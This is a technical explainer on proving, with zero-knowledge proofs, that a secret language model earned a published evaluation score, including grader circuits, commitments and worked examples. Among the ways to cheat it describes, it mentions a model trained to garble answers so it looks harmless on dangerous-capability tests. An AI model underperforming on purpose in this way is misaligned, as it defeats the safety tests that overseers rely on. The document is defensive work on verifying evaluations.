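# Proving the grading of open-ended outputs in cryptographically verified evaluations of language models

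## What a verified evaluation is and why open-ended answers make it hard to score

A verified evaluation is a test of a machine-learning model whose published result comes with a cryptographic proof. In an ordinary evaluation of a language model, a developer runs the model on a set of questions, marks the answers and publishes the average. Each question, called an item, comes with a reference answer, a written rubric or a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly) to mark against. The model under test is the candidate model, and the procedure that scores its answer to an item is the grader. In a verified evaluation, the developer also publishes the proof, a short file that lets anyone check that one particular model gave the answers behind the average, while the model itself stays secret. The proof may or may not cover the marking as well, which matters little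 for a multiple-choice test but a great deal for essays, explanations and computer programs.

Verified evaluations are needed because developers want to keep a model's weights private, while readers, such as customers or regulators, want to know whether its score is true and cannot repeat the test without the weights. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, describe the present arrangement as an honour system run by the vendors themselves. Querying the model through a public interface helps only in part, since it costs money and some models, such as those that screen job applicants, have no public interface.

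South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, distinguish two ways to cheat. A developer can announce a score that none of its models achieves, or it can earn the score with one model and then serve customers another, perhaps because the other is cheaper to run. They compare the second to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, since a vendor could tune a model for safety at some cost in performance, report the safety results, and then serve the untuned version.

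### The cryptographic parts

The remedy starts with a commitment, a short value that the developer computes from the weights and publishes. The value does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the originals. Many systems use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size, as the commitment. The same method works for test data. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can hide the weights, the inputs or both, and that publishes a hash of whatever is hidden.

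Write H(W) for the commitment to weights W, f(x, W) for the model's answer to item x, r for that item's reference answer and g for the grader. A fully verified score s on N items is then a proof of this statement: the developer knows weights W such that

H(W) = h and (1/N) · Σ g(f(xᵢ, W), rᵢ) = s.

The values h and s are public, and in the simplest case so are the items, the reference answers and the grader. W is private. The developer is the prover, who makes the proof, and the reader is the verifier, who checks it. The witness is the private data that the prover works from, including every intermediate number in the computation.

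Readers can rely on such a proof because it is sound, meaning that a false statement passes verification only with negligible probability. A developer whose model scores 60% therefore has no practical way to make a valid proof that it scores 90%. Developers can publish the proof because it is also zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The statement itself can reveal information about the model, though. In South and colleagues' system, a reader can tell whether the secret model is an image network or a transformer (the architecture of most language models), because the structure of the computation is public even when the weights are not.

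To prove a computation, someone must first write it as a circuit, which is a set of equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers with arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed prime. Each equation is a constraint that the witness must satisfy. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give the standard example of a matrix multiplication, which becomes a great many multiply-and-add constraints. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints.

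Some steps fit badly into equations, such as replacing every negative number with zero, which neural networks do constantly. For these steps, the prover uses a table of all valid input–output pairs, fixed in advance, and a lookup argument, a proof that every pair used in the computation appears in the table. The amount of computation this takes depends on the number of lookups and the size of the table.

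Ordinary code can compute a maximum with one function call, but to prove one, South and colleagues combine constraints with a lookup. Suppose the prover claims that m is the largest of a list of integers x₁, x₂ and so on, as when a language model picks its highest-scoring next token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). For each entry, the circuit has a value yᵢ equal to xᵢ − (m − 1), with negative results replaced by zero through a lookup. An entry below m gives 0, an entry equal to m gives 1, and an entry above m gives 2 or more. The constraint yᵢ(yᵢ − 1) = 0 allows only 0 and 1, so no entry can exceed m. A further check that the yᵢ are not all zero guarantees that m is in the list.

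A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, saves most developers from writing circuits by hand, which is laborious and error-prone. Specialists build one circuit for a processor's instruction set, usually the open RISC-V design. Other people can then write an ordinary program, called the guest program, and prove that it ran correctly. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The machine runs the program one instruction at a time and records registers and memory in a table called the execution trace, which becomes the witness. Constraints require each row to match what the instruction should have done. For an addition, the output register must hold the sum of the two inputs modulo 2³². The prover then makes a short proof that every constraint holds, and the verifier checks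 it without running the program or seeing the trace.

The verifier also has to know which program ran. According to RISC Zero's *Receipts 101*, the documentation of one such machine, the proof comes with the program's public outputs, and the verifier checks it against an image ID that identifies the guest program. A reader who has the source code can work out the ID independently. *ZeroOS* (2025), a paper on system software for guest programs, notes that the compute needed for proving grows with the length of the trace, so slow programs also take more compute to prove. Guest programs must also be deterministic, so the time of day or a random number can enter only through an explicit interface, and the proved statement has to account for that input.

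### The first general demonstration

Proofs of model accuracy predate the language-model boom. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) could prove the accuracy of a secret image classifier on a public dataset. Proving a single prediction by a network with 15 million parameters took 88.3 seconds, and the paper extended the method to the same network's accuracy on 20 images. The scheme covered only convolutional networks, which are used mostly for images.

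South and colleagues' system accepts any model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. They ran it on models ranging from linear regression and random forests to a small transformer. They claim this is the first end-to-end demonstration of evaluation proofs on arbitrary models, though "arbitrary" refers far more to the type of model than to its size.

The developer first converts the model into a circuit, which yields a large proving key for the developer and a tiny verification key for everyone else. The developer then runs the model over the test set in the normal way and quantises the results, replacing floating-point numbers with low-precision integers that suit the circuit. Quantisation can shift outputs by a few percent and reduce accuracy, but the developer can see its effect on the score before generating any proofs. Strictly speaking, the proved score belongs to the quantised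 model. The developer then generates one proof per item, with the weights as a private input and the item as a public one. Each proof includes the model's output and the weight hash H(W), so a reader can confirm that the same model answered every item.

The weight hash also lets customers check for a switched model. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the model with the same hash gives that answer to that input. The proof covers only answers that somebody challenges, and it shows that the committed model can produce the answer, not that the provider used it at the time. Proofs also cannot fix a bad test. South and colleagues concede that a developer could train a model to do well on the benchmark and little else, and that this model would pass every check.

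South and colleagues describe three ways for a developer to publish the results. The simplest is a bundle, a compressed folder of all the per-item proofs with the outputs in plain view. Readers check the proofs and calculate the score or any other measure they want. With a face-recognition model, for example, they could break overall accuracy down by race and sex. But competitors can train a copycat model on the published outputs. The bundle for a small network tested on a standard set of handwritten digits was less than 100 megabytes.

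An aggregated proof replaces the folder with a single proof that all the item proofs are valid, and lists the outputs together. It makes sense on a blockchain, where every check costs money, but the outputs remain visible and the aggregation circuit can grow large. The last package is a custom circuit that checks the item proofs, computes the metric, and releases only the metric, so the outputs stay private. However, the developer has to do more proving, somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score, and the circuit needs rewriting for each new output format or measure of accuracy. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes much the same design as "verifiable testing", in which a circuit yields a proof only if the model meets a performance requirement, and also outputs the test metric.

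The largest language model in the experiments was a version of nanoGPT, an open-source reimplementation of GPT-2, cut down to 250,000 parameters. Proving one inference took 9.4 million constraints and 2,781 seconds, while verifying the proof took 2.69 seconds. The proving key was 219 gigabytes. Proving has since become faster. *Sable* (2026), for example, reports proofs for a large language model that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. But proving still takes much longer than verifying, and the problem of how to handle long answers remains.

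### One token or many

Multiple-choice answers are the easy case. In a benchmark such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, the candidate model answers each question in one inference by producing a single token, the letter of its choice. The grader checks whether that token's position in the vocabulary matches the position of the correct letter. This check takes almost no computation compared with the 9.4 million constraints of a single nanoGPT inference, and adding up the matches over all items takes hardly more. A developer could keep every answer secret and still prove the score with about as much computation as proving the answers.

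Free text makes this harder in two ways. First, proving takes longer because the model runs one inference for each token it writes. Under the nanoGPT figures, proving a 200-token answer would have taken about six and a half days on one machine, though the proofs can run in parallel because the developer generates the whole text beforehand, and proving has since become faster. Second, a grader can't mark a 200-token answer by comparing one number with another.

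South and colleagues encountered this problem with HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the model writes a function and unit tests decide whether it works. If the code is public, the developer can bundle the token-by-token proofs, and an inspector can confirm that the committed model wrote the code and then run the tests, so the grading needs no cryptographic proof. If the developer wants to hide the code and prove only that it passes, the proof must verify every inference, show that the inferences are in the right order, with each starting from the tokens that came before, and show that the code ran correctly and gave the right output. South and colleagues call this much harder, and they report no such proof.

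Readers of a public bundle can grade the answers themselves, and can regrade them with a different grader if the developer's seems too generous. They cannot do this when a proof hides the outputs, so the grading has to happen inside the proof, and readers depend on the grader the developer chose. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the answers, but many will not want to, either because of copycat models or because the test items are confidential and the answers would reveal them.

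### Four kinds of grader

The work of moving the grader inside depends on the type of grader. Evaluation software offers a fairly standard set. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the documentation for one toolkit, lists separate modules for comparing text, extracting patterns, running code in a sandbox and asking a language model to judge. OpenAI offers string checks, text similarity, a scoring model and Python code, though it is now deprecating these graders. Nearly all the graders on offer fall into four kinds.

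| Grader | Typical answer | What it needs besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | A name, a number, a letter | The reference answer and the rules for ignoring case, spaces or punctuation |
| Regular expression | A final result inside a longer text | The pattern to search for and the reference answer |
| Unit tests | A computer program | The test code and an environment that can run it |
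| Judge (a language model) | An essay, an explanation, advice | The question, a rubric or reference answer, a prompt template, the judge's weights, and a rule for reading its verdict |

The difficulty in proving a string comparison is mostly in its rules for what counts as a match. Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a matching scorer that ignores case and spacing by default. In its numeric mode, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, it also strips currency signs, thousands separators and formatting marks, so that "$1,200" and "1200" count as equal. A proof has to cover each of these steps. Some text comparisons also involve a neural network. For example, one of the similarity measures that OpenAI lists compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text that a separate model produces.

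A regular expression is a formal search pattern, such as "the word Answer, a colon, then a number". It suits models that reason at length before giving a result. Many models do this even on multiple-choice tests, so NVIDIA's toolkit includes a pattern that extracts the chosen letter from running text. The score depends on the pattern as well as the model. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer without the expected pattern counts as incorrect, so a model that solves the problem but formats the answer incorrectly gets no credit.

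Unit tests score code by its behaviour and ignore its wording. A proof of the grading must therefore cover running the code in its programming language, and nobody could have prepared a circuit for that code in advance because the candidate model has only just written it.

The judge can grade answers that the other graders cannot, but it also requires the most proving. UK AISI's *model graded* describes the default judge in Inspect, which receives a prompt built from a template and replies with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. This reply is itself free text, so a regular expression has to extract the letter. Users can also choose several judges, which grade independently before a further rule combines their grades. To prove a single item with several judges, a developer would have to prove each judge's inference on a prompt that contains the candidate model's hidden answer,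 then the extraction of each letter, and then the combination of the grades.

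## Binding the answer, the grader and the score in one proof

A reader who cannot see the answers has only a score and a proof, so the statement the developer proved matters a great deal. For open-ended answers, that statement has to cover the weights, the items, the grader and the steps between them, and most of the difficulty is in those steps.

### The full statement

Let W be the candidate model's weights and D the list of N items. Item i is a question xᵢ with its reference answer, tests or rubric rᵢ. Let g be the grader, including its settings, and z the public rules for generating an answer, such as its maximum length. Three commitments (h_W, h_D and h_g), the number of items N and the total score S are public. The developer proves that it knows W, D, g and a list of answers for which all of these lines hold:

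Com(W) = h_W, Com(D) = h_D, Com(g) = h_g

tᵢ = f(xᵢ, W, z), aᵢ = text(tᵢ), sᵢ = g(xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ), for every i from 1 to N

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

Here tᵢ is the answer as a sequence of tokens, and aᵢ is the same answer as the text given to the grader. In words, the commitments open to one set of weights, one list of items and one grader. Each answer is what those weights produce on that item, each score is what that grader returns for that answer, and the published total is the sum of the scores. Partial credit must be scored in whole numbers, so half marks become 1 out of 2.

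Com stands for a commitment with a random number mixed in, not a bare hash. A bare hash may be safe for billions of weights, but anyone could uncover a short answer such as "Answer: 102" by hashing likely answers until one matched. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Artemis*, warn that developers can easily overlook this kind of leak. EZKL, the toolkit South and colleagues used in their experiments, can tie a proof to a commitment very quickly, but this method omits the random number and so loses the zero-knowledge property.

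Proving the first line of the statement can also take more computing than proving the model's computation. The usual method recomputes the commitment inside the circuit, which Lycklama and colleagues find takes more than 90% of the prover's time for some larger models. Their method cuts the overhead for VGG, an image network, from 11.5x to 1.1x.

The proof establishes only that the developer knows some weights that fit the statement. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can announce a large architecture, fill it with a small model plus "ghost weights" that do almost nothing, and still make valid proofs. A proved score therefore belongs to the committed weights and doesn't support any claim about the model's size or how much computation it needs.

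The same weakness is worse for the items and the grader. A developer could write four trivial questions and a grader that returns 1 for any input, commit to both, and prove a score of 4 out of 4, and every line of the statement would be true. South and colleagues concede that results on a private benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum", and suggest proving separate facts about the dataset under the same hash. Otherwise, someone the reader trusts has to write or inspect the items and the grader, or the developer has to publish them.

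### From tokens to text

South and colleagues treat the tokeniser, the program that converts text to token numbers and back, as public and leave it outside the proof. This works when the answers are public, because readers can do the conversion themselves. If the developer hides the answers, the conversion has to go inside the proof. This is fairly easy to do with a public table that lists the characters for each token, a lookup argument that proves each piece of text comes from the table, and constraints that join the pieces in order.

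Questions are harder to handle, because several token sequences can spell the same text and the model may answer them differently. A developer who can choose among these sequences could try several and keep the one that scores best. The simplest remedy is to commit to the exact token sequence that the model receives for each question, including any chat formatting. Whoever inspects the items can then check that the sequence is the normal one.

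The proof must also establish where the answer ends. Suppose the right answer is 366 and the model writes "Answer: 366. Checking again, Answer: 365". If the developer proves the tokens one by one and stops after the first sentence, every proven token is the model's output, but a wrong answer is graded as correct. The circuit must therefore check that the sequence ends at the model's first end marker or at the length limit in z, whichever comes first.

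Many models reason at length before they answer, and evaluation software often deletes this reasoning before grading. The deletion can change the score, since the reasoning may mention answers that the model later rejects. If the deletion happens outside the proof, the developer can delete whatever it likes. The deletion rule should therefore be part of g, and the grader's circuit should start from the full token sequence. The prover can supply the position of the cut as a private hint, and the circuit can check that the marker closing the reasoning is there and is the last one in the sequence. The rule must also cover outputs with no closing marker, as when the model runs out of tokens while reasoning.

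In all these cases, the ordinary software that prepares the data has to agree with the circuit that checks it. Krishnan, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkStrudul* that developers normally write the two separately and that a mismatch can be a catastrophic security flaw. They propose a programming language in which the developer writes the logic once and the compiler produces both versions.

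Even with the text settled, a developer who controls the random numbers used to pick tokens could re-run an item until it liked the answer. Gong and colleagues consider systems in which a public, committed seed determines the random choices. Always taking the highest-scoring token avoids the need for a seed, but two tokens can tie, especially after quantisation. If the proof checks only that no token scores higher than the chosen one, the prover can take either. The rules in z should settle ties, for example in favour of the lower token number.

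### Two proofs, one answer

A developer could put the model and the grader in one large circuit, but a system that is good at proving neural networks is often poor at proving Python execution. It therefore makes sense to use two systems, as zkAgent does by joining model proofs with zkVM proofs. However, two sound proofs can still fail to show that the model earned its score. A developer could prove that its model gave some answer to item 7, and separately prove that the grader gives full marks to a different answer, written by a human expert.

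A shared commitment fixes this. The model proof has a public output cᵢ = Com(aᵢ), and the grader proof takes the same cᵢ as a public input and proves that the committed text earns the score sᵢ. The verifier checks that cᵢ is the same in both proofs. Since the developer cannot open cᵢ to a different text, both proofs must be about the same answer. Both should also include h_D and the item's number, or the developer could mark its answer to item 7 against the reference for item 8.

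Developers do get this comparison wrong, even though it sounds simple. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in systems that use these proofs, describes a "proof composition error", in which developers spread the logic over several proofs and the verifier fails to link them. Of the 13 flaws the survey counts in the code that connects proofs to applications, two are of this kind. Another nine involve unchecked data, where the application doesn't enforce the conditions on public inputs that the circuit relies on. The survey found no defences designed specifically for this connecting code.

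The two proofs also have to encode the answer the same way. If the model proof commits to token numbers and the grader proof commits to text, the commitments won't match even when the developer is honest. The hash functions may differ too. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses Poseidon, a hash designed for circuits, while ordinary programs mostly use hashes such as SHA-256, which need far more constraints in a circuit. One of the two proofs then has to compute the hash that suits it less well. Circuits also pad short answers to a standard size, so the commitment must fix the answer's true length.

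The developer can make an outer proof that checks the model proof and the grader proof and confirms that their commitments match, so the verifier doesn't have to compare them. The values cᵢ and sᵢ are private inputs to the outer proof, and the reader sees only the final statement. The outer circuit must also fix which inner programs it accepts, or the developer could substitute a valid proof for a more lenient grader. *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for proving which dataset a model was trained on, also combines its part-proofs into one. Its final proof shows that the prover knows secret values that open all the public commitments, and the time to verify it doesn't grow with the number of layers in the model.

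### Every item, once

A developer could inflate a score by leaving bad results out of the sum or counting an easy item twice. To prevent this, the commitment to D must fix the position of every item, commonly with a Merkle tree. The builder hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an item is at a particular position, the prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The circuit combines these with the item's hash, level by level, and compares the result with the root. For 1,000 items this takes ten levels.

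A developer could use the same item several times and still prove that each graded item is somewhere in the tree. *SoK* describes a similar danger in Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. Each deposit has a serial number that the user submits when withdrawing. If the service didn't check that each number was new, a user could withdraw the same deposit repeatedly and drain the funds. An evaluation circuit prevents items from being reused by checking positions 1 to N in order.

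The developer can also build the total one item at a time, following a pattern that Krishnan and colleagues describe for zkVMs. To prove n steps of a program, the prover verifies a proof of the first n − 1 steps and then proves one more. In an evaluation, proof k would show that the first k items score Sₖ in total. To make it, the prover verifies proof k − 1, proves that item k earns sₖ, and sets Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + sₖ, with S₀ = 0. The reader receives only proof N, so the running totals stay private.

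N should count every item in the list, including those without a usable answer. Suppose a model passes 300 of 400 items and its software crashes on 40 others. Its score is 75%, but a developer who leaves out the crashed items can report 83%.

None of this helps if the list is bad, for example because it contains the same question fifty times. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how an auditor could check a benchmark that its owner wants to keep private. The auditor inspects only 100 items, chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of the items in the benchmark were good, the probability that all 100 would pass is less than about 0.006. To prevent the owner from showing the auditor a good benchmark and then using a poor one in the evaluation, *TRUCE* has the owner give the same commitment to the auditor and the developer, and prove that the evaluation used the committed benchmark.

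### A fail needs a proof too

Suppose a developer submits proofs only for items that its model passes, and readers count the rest as fails. The developer can't inflate the score, because each proof is sound, but it can lower the score by withholding proofs, so the published score is only a lower bound on the true one.

A lower bound on the score is enough for a claim such as "the model solves at least 80% of these problems". Safety tests often need an upper bound instead. A developer may want to show that its model gives harmful advice on fewer than 2% of prompts, or that it can't do most of the tasks involved in making a weapon. If the developer can mark correct answers as wrong, it can prove a score as low as it likes.

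A comparison of two numbers shows the difference. Let a be the model's answer, r the reference and s the score. The constraint

s · (a − r) = 0

rules out s = 1 for a wrong answer, because a − r is then not zero. But s = 0 satisfies it for every answer, right or wrong. A second constraint removes that freedom:

(a − r) · u = 1 − s

The prover chooses u. If a equals r, the left side is zero whatever u is, so s must be 1. If a and r differ, the first constraint makes s equal 0, and the prover sets u to the inverse of a − r, which always exists in a finite field. So each pair of a and r has only one valid score.

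In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a two-sided guarantee for a simpler kind of score, such as the model's prediction error on a set of test sequences. Their soundness theorem limits the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong value, whether too high or too low. They estimate the security at about 127 bits, far beyond what a cheating prover could break by brute force. Their proving times, 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, are sums of timings for individual operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof might take longer.

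Graders for open-ended answers have more outcomes than pass and fail, and the developer has to prove each of them. "Unparsable" must mean that the circuit searched the whole text and found no final answer, since otherwise the developer could decline to point to one. "Timed out" must mean that the program was still running after a number of instructions set in the committed grader, because a time limit in seconds would let the developer cause a timeout by using a slow machine. A failed test inside a zkVM must also leave a provable record. The grader then gives exactly one outcome for every possible text, and the developer cannot validly prove the total if it leaves out the proof for any item.

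How many points each outcome earns is a separate decision. UK AISI's policy is to mark answers without the expected pattern as incorrect. This is reasonable in a maths test but riskier in a test for dangerous abilities, where a developer could make its model look harmless by training it to garble its answers.

### Who commits first

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor first chooses the formula for the score and the range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the developer can't train on those sequences or pick the saved version of the model that does best on them. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes an earlier protocol in which the customer also commits to the test set before handing it over, so the customer can't swap in a harder test later.

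In Liang and colleagues' setup, the developer knows the scoring formula from the start. This matters less for a standard formula than for an essay rubric. If the rubric gives marks for citing sources, a developer who has read it can train the model to cite sources, real or invented. It is therefore safer for the evaluator to hide the rubric, the grader and the items until the developer has committed to the weights.

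| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The evaluator commits to the items, rubric and grader before seeing any of the model's answers | Choosing questions or marking rules to get a particular result |
| The developer commits to the weights before the evaluator opens the items, rubric and grader | Training on the test, or picking the version of the model that suits it |
| Someone other than the developer draws the random seed after both commitments | Choosing the weights or the seed to get better answers |

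Developers who write their own graders should commit to them before running the model. Otherwise they could try several regular expressions on the answers and publish the highest score.

Committing to the weights first also lets the evaluator test on a random sample. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* calculates that about 600 random items are enough to check a claimed accuracy to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

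The order does little for a public benchmark, since developers may have had the questions for years. It also doesn't stop a developer from committing to twenty versions of a model and publishing only the best result, unless there is a public register of commitments and a rule that every commitment must have a published score.

A more awkward problem is that the developer needs the questions to run the model and make the proof, so the items can be hidden only from readers. After one evaluation, the developer could train its next model on them before committing to that model. Rajore and colleagues' platform can keep the items from the developer by running the model through an encrypted protocol between the developer and the benchmark's owner. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this took about 12 seconds per sample, compared with 0.05 seconds for an ordinary run. The most efficient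 protocols of this type also assume that both parties follow the protocol.

### What the total reveals

The total is part of the public statement, so the proof doesn't hide it. A total of pass-or-fail scores on N items can take N + 1 values, so it carries at most log₂(N + 1) bits of information, or about 10 bits for 1,000 items. A reader learns little about any one item from the total unless it is 0 or N, in which case they know every score.

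Repeated totals reveal more than a single total. If a developer publishes one total for a list of items and another for the same list plus one new item, the difference is the model's score on the new item. Someone who can query the model could then use that score to test a guess about the question. Subtotals by topic also reveal more than one overall total.

The proof's size can also leak information if it depends on the number of tokens in the answers. Hiding the lengths takes more proving because, as Krishnan and colleagues explain, when a computation's path depends on hidden data, the circuit has to cover every path it could take. A developer who wants to hide the lengths must in effect prove each answer as if it had run to the maximum length.

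### Four items, worked through

Suppose an evaluator writes four questions and a simple grader. The grader finds the last "Answer:" in the text, takes the whole number after it and compares it with the reference. If it finds no "Answer:" followed by a whole number, the outcome is unparsable. A pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

| Item | Question | Reference | Model's answer | Outcome | Score | Running total |
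|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 17 × 6 is 102. Answer: 102 | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | How many days are in a leap year? | 366 | Answer: 366. Checking again, Answer: 365 | Fail | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | How many sides does a hexagon have? | 6 | It has six sides. | Unparsable | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | What is the next prime after 31? | 37 | Answer: 37 | Pass | 1 | 2 |

Everything in this table is private, apart from the final total. The other private values are the weights, the token sequences t₁ to t₄, the answer commitments c₁ to c₄, the inner proofs, the random numbers in the commitments, the neighbouring hashes in the Merkle tree and the intermediate numbers of the computation. The public values are these:

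| Public value | In this case |
|---|---|
| h_W | The commitment to the weights |
| h_D | The root of a Merkle tree with four items |
| h_g and g | The commitment to the grader, and the grader itself, which the evaluator published after the developer committed to the weights |
| z | At most 64 tokens; always take the highest-scoring token; the lower token number wins a tie |
| Model architecture, tokeniser and verification key | Available to anyone who wants to check the proof |
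| N | 4 |
| S | 2 |
| The proof | One outer proof that covers all four items |

Let l₁ to l₄ be the hashes of the four items. The root is H(H(l₁, l₂), H(l₃, l₄)). To prove that the hexagon question is item 3, the prover supplies l₄ and H(l₁, l₂), and the circuit recomputes the root.

A developer who wants a better score can't drop the hexagon question and claim 2 out of 3, because the statement requires all four positions. Putting a second copy of the multiplication question in position 2 also fails, because the hashes no longer lead to h_D. Cutting the leap-year answer after "366" fails because the shortened answer doesn't end with an end marker and is well under 64 tokens long. A developer who wants a lower score can't call item 1 unparsable, because the circuit finds "Answer: 102" in the text and only a pass has a valid proof.

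The reader learns that the model passed two of the four items, but can't tell that it knew how many sides a hexagon has and merely ignored the format. The developer could also publish how many answers were unparsable. The total alone leaves 24 possible combinations of pass, fail and unparsable. The extra number reduces them to 12, so the reader learns one more bit about the hidden results.

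## Exact-match and numeric graders in circuits

An exact-match grader finds the final answer in the reply, removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters or the comma in "1,200", and compares the result with the reference. The comparison takes very few constraints, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences matter.

Finding the answer in a reply is a pattern search, and the circuit for it depends on the pattern. In every case, the prover ends up with a starting position, and the circuit has to read the bytes from there. The circuit can treat the reply as a list of (position, byte) pairs. If the answer starts at position 840, a lookup argument shows that (840, b₁), (841, b₂) and so on are all in the list. This takes at least one constraint per byte of the reply, so for a long reply it needs more constraints than all the later steps combined.

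### Normalising with a table

Suppose the circuit has copied out an answer of up to 32 bytes and filled the unused places with zeros. To normalise it, the circuit uses a public table with 256 rows, one for each possible byte. Each row gives the normalised byte and a keep flag, which is 1 if the character stays and 0 if it goes. These are some of the rows:

| Byte | Character | Normalised byte | Keep |
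|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | A | 97 (a) | 1 |
| 97 | a | 97 (a) | 1 |
| 49 | 1 | 49 (1) | 1 |
| 44 | comma | 44 | 0 |
| 32 | space | 32 | 0 |
| 0 | padding | 0 | 0 |

For each byte b of the answer, the prover supplies a normalised byte n and a flag k, and a lookup argument shows that (b, n, k) is a row of the table. Liang and colleagues use an argument of this type for the non-linear steps in a language model, and it works for text too. With a random number r, the prover folds each triple into one number, c = b + r·n + r²·k, and folds the rows of the table into t₁ to t₂₅₆ in the same way. It also states how often it used each row, as m₁ to m₂₅₆. With another random number β, the circuit checks that

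Σ 1/(β + cᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

A triple that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can match, except with negligible probability. The verifier has to build the table itself, because a prover that chose the table could turn every 3 into a 7.

The table can cause wrong answers to be marked correct. If it ignores case, Co (cobalt) matches CO (carbon monoxide) on a chemistry test. If it drops commas and spaces, the coordinates (1, 23) and (12, 3) both become "(123)". Non-ASCII characters cause another problem because they take up several bytes. In UTF-8, the pound sign is the bytes 194 and 163, but 163 is also the second byte of ã, so a table that drops every 163 corrupts Portuguese words. To strip pound signs correctly, the circuit has to check pairs of bytes.

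### Comparing two strings with one number

After normalising, the circuit has to skip the dropped characters and keep the others in order. It could write out the shortened string, but it is simpler to compute a fingerprint of the string directly. Let x be a random number from the field. The fingerprint F starts at 0, and for each byte the circuit sets

Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ · ((x − 1) · Fᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ).

If k is 1, this simplifies to Fᵢ = x · Fᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ, which shifts the earlier characters up by one power of x and adds the new one. If k is 0, the fingerprint doesn't change, as if the character weren't there. With x = 10, to keep the numbers small, the answer "1,200" gives these values:

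| Character | Normalised byte | Keep | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 49 |
| , | 44 | 0 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 540 |
| 0 | 48 | 1 | 5,448 |
| 0 | 48 | 1 | 54,528 |

The reference "1200" also has the fingerprint 54,528. The fingerprint is a random linear combination of the kept characters, with powers of x as the weights, so it depends on their order. Padding adds nothing to the fingerprint because its keep flag is 0.

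Two different strings of up to 32 characters can have the same fingerprint, but for at most 31 values of x. In a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, like the one Liang and colleagues use, the chance of drawing one of these values is below 2⁻²⁵⁰. Some fast proof systems use fields of only about 2³¹ elements, where the chance would be about one in 70 million. That is too high when a prover can try repeatedly on its own computer, so these systems draw x from a larger extension of the field.

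x must also be drawn after the prover has committed to both strings, and in practice it comes from a hash of the commitments. If the prover knew in advance that x was 10, it could cheat by looking for different strings that give the same value, such as "12" and "0<", which both give 540.

### The is-zero test

Let d be the answer's fingerprint minus the reference's. The score s should be 1 if d is zero and 0 otherwise. The circuit enforces this with the two constraints from the previous section, rearranged, where w is the helper value that the prover supplies:

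s = 1 − d·w

s·d = 0

If d is 0, the first equation makes s equal to 1. If d is not 0, the second makes s equal to 0, and the prover sets w to the inverse of d.

Programmers usually take these constraints from a library. Circom, a common language for writing circuits, has a template called IsZero, and arnaucube's copy of the code contains the same two equations. The prover finds w by division, outside the circuit. RareSkills' *Compute Then Constrain* describes the general technique of doing the awkward calculation outside the circuit, then adding constraints that hold only if the result is right. The circuit must also constrain the score to depend on the result of the equality test. zkSecurity shows a circuit that appears to require x to equal y, but it never uses the output of Circom's equality test, so both can take any value.

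For a 32-byte answer and a 32-byte reference, the count looks like this:

| Step | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Normalise the answer (one lookup per byte) | 32 |
| Fingerprint the answer | 32 |
| Normalise the reference | 32 |
| Fingerprint the reference | 32 |
| Is-zero test | 2 |
| Total | 130 |

This count treats multiplication by a known random number as free, which it is in many proof systems. The lookup table adds at most a few hundred constraints, shared across all the items. A circuit without lookups would need 256 constraints just to split the 32 bytes of the answer into bits.

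South and colleagues' nanoGPT inference had about 70,000 times as many constraints as the grader. Even the bookkeeping around the grader takes more constraints than the grader itself. A hash designed for circuits takes a few hundred constraints, and showing that a reference is in a list of 1,000 items takes ten such hashes. Saving on proving is therefore no reason to choose a strict matcher over a lenient one, at least for text of this length.

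### Numbers and fractions

A numeric grader must accept 3.141 when the reference is 3.14 and the tolerance is 0.01. The circuit turns the text into a whole number the same way it computes fingerprints, but with 10 for x and the digits for the bytes. It also counts the digits after the decimal point and scales every number to the same number of decimal places. With three places, the answer becomes 3141, the reference 3140 and the tolerance 10.

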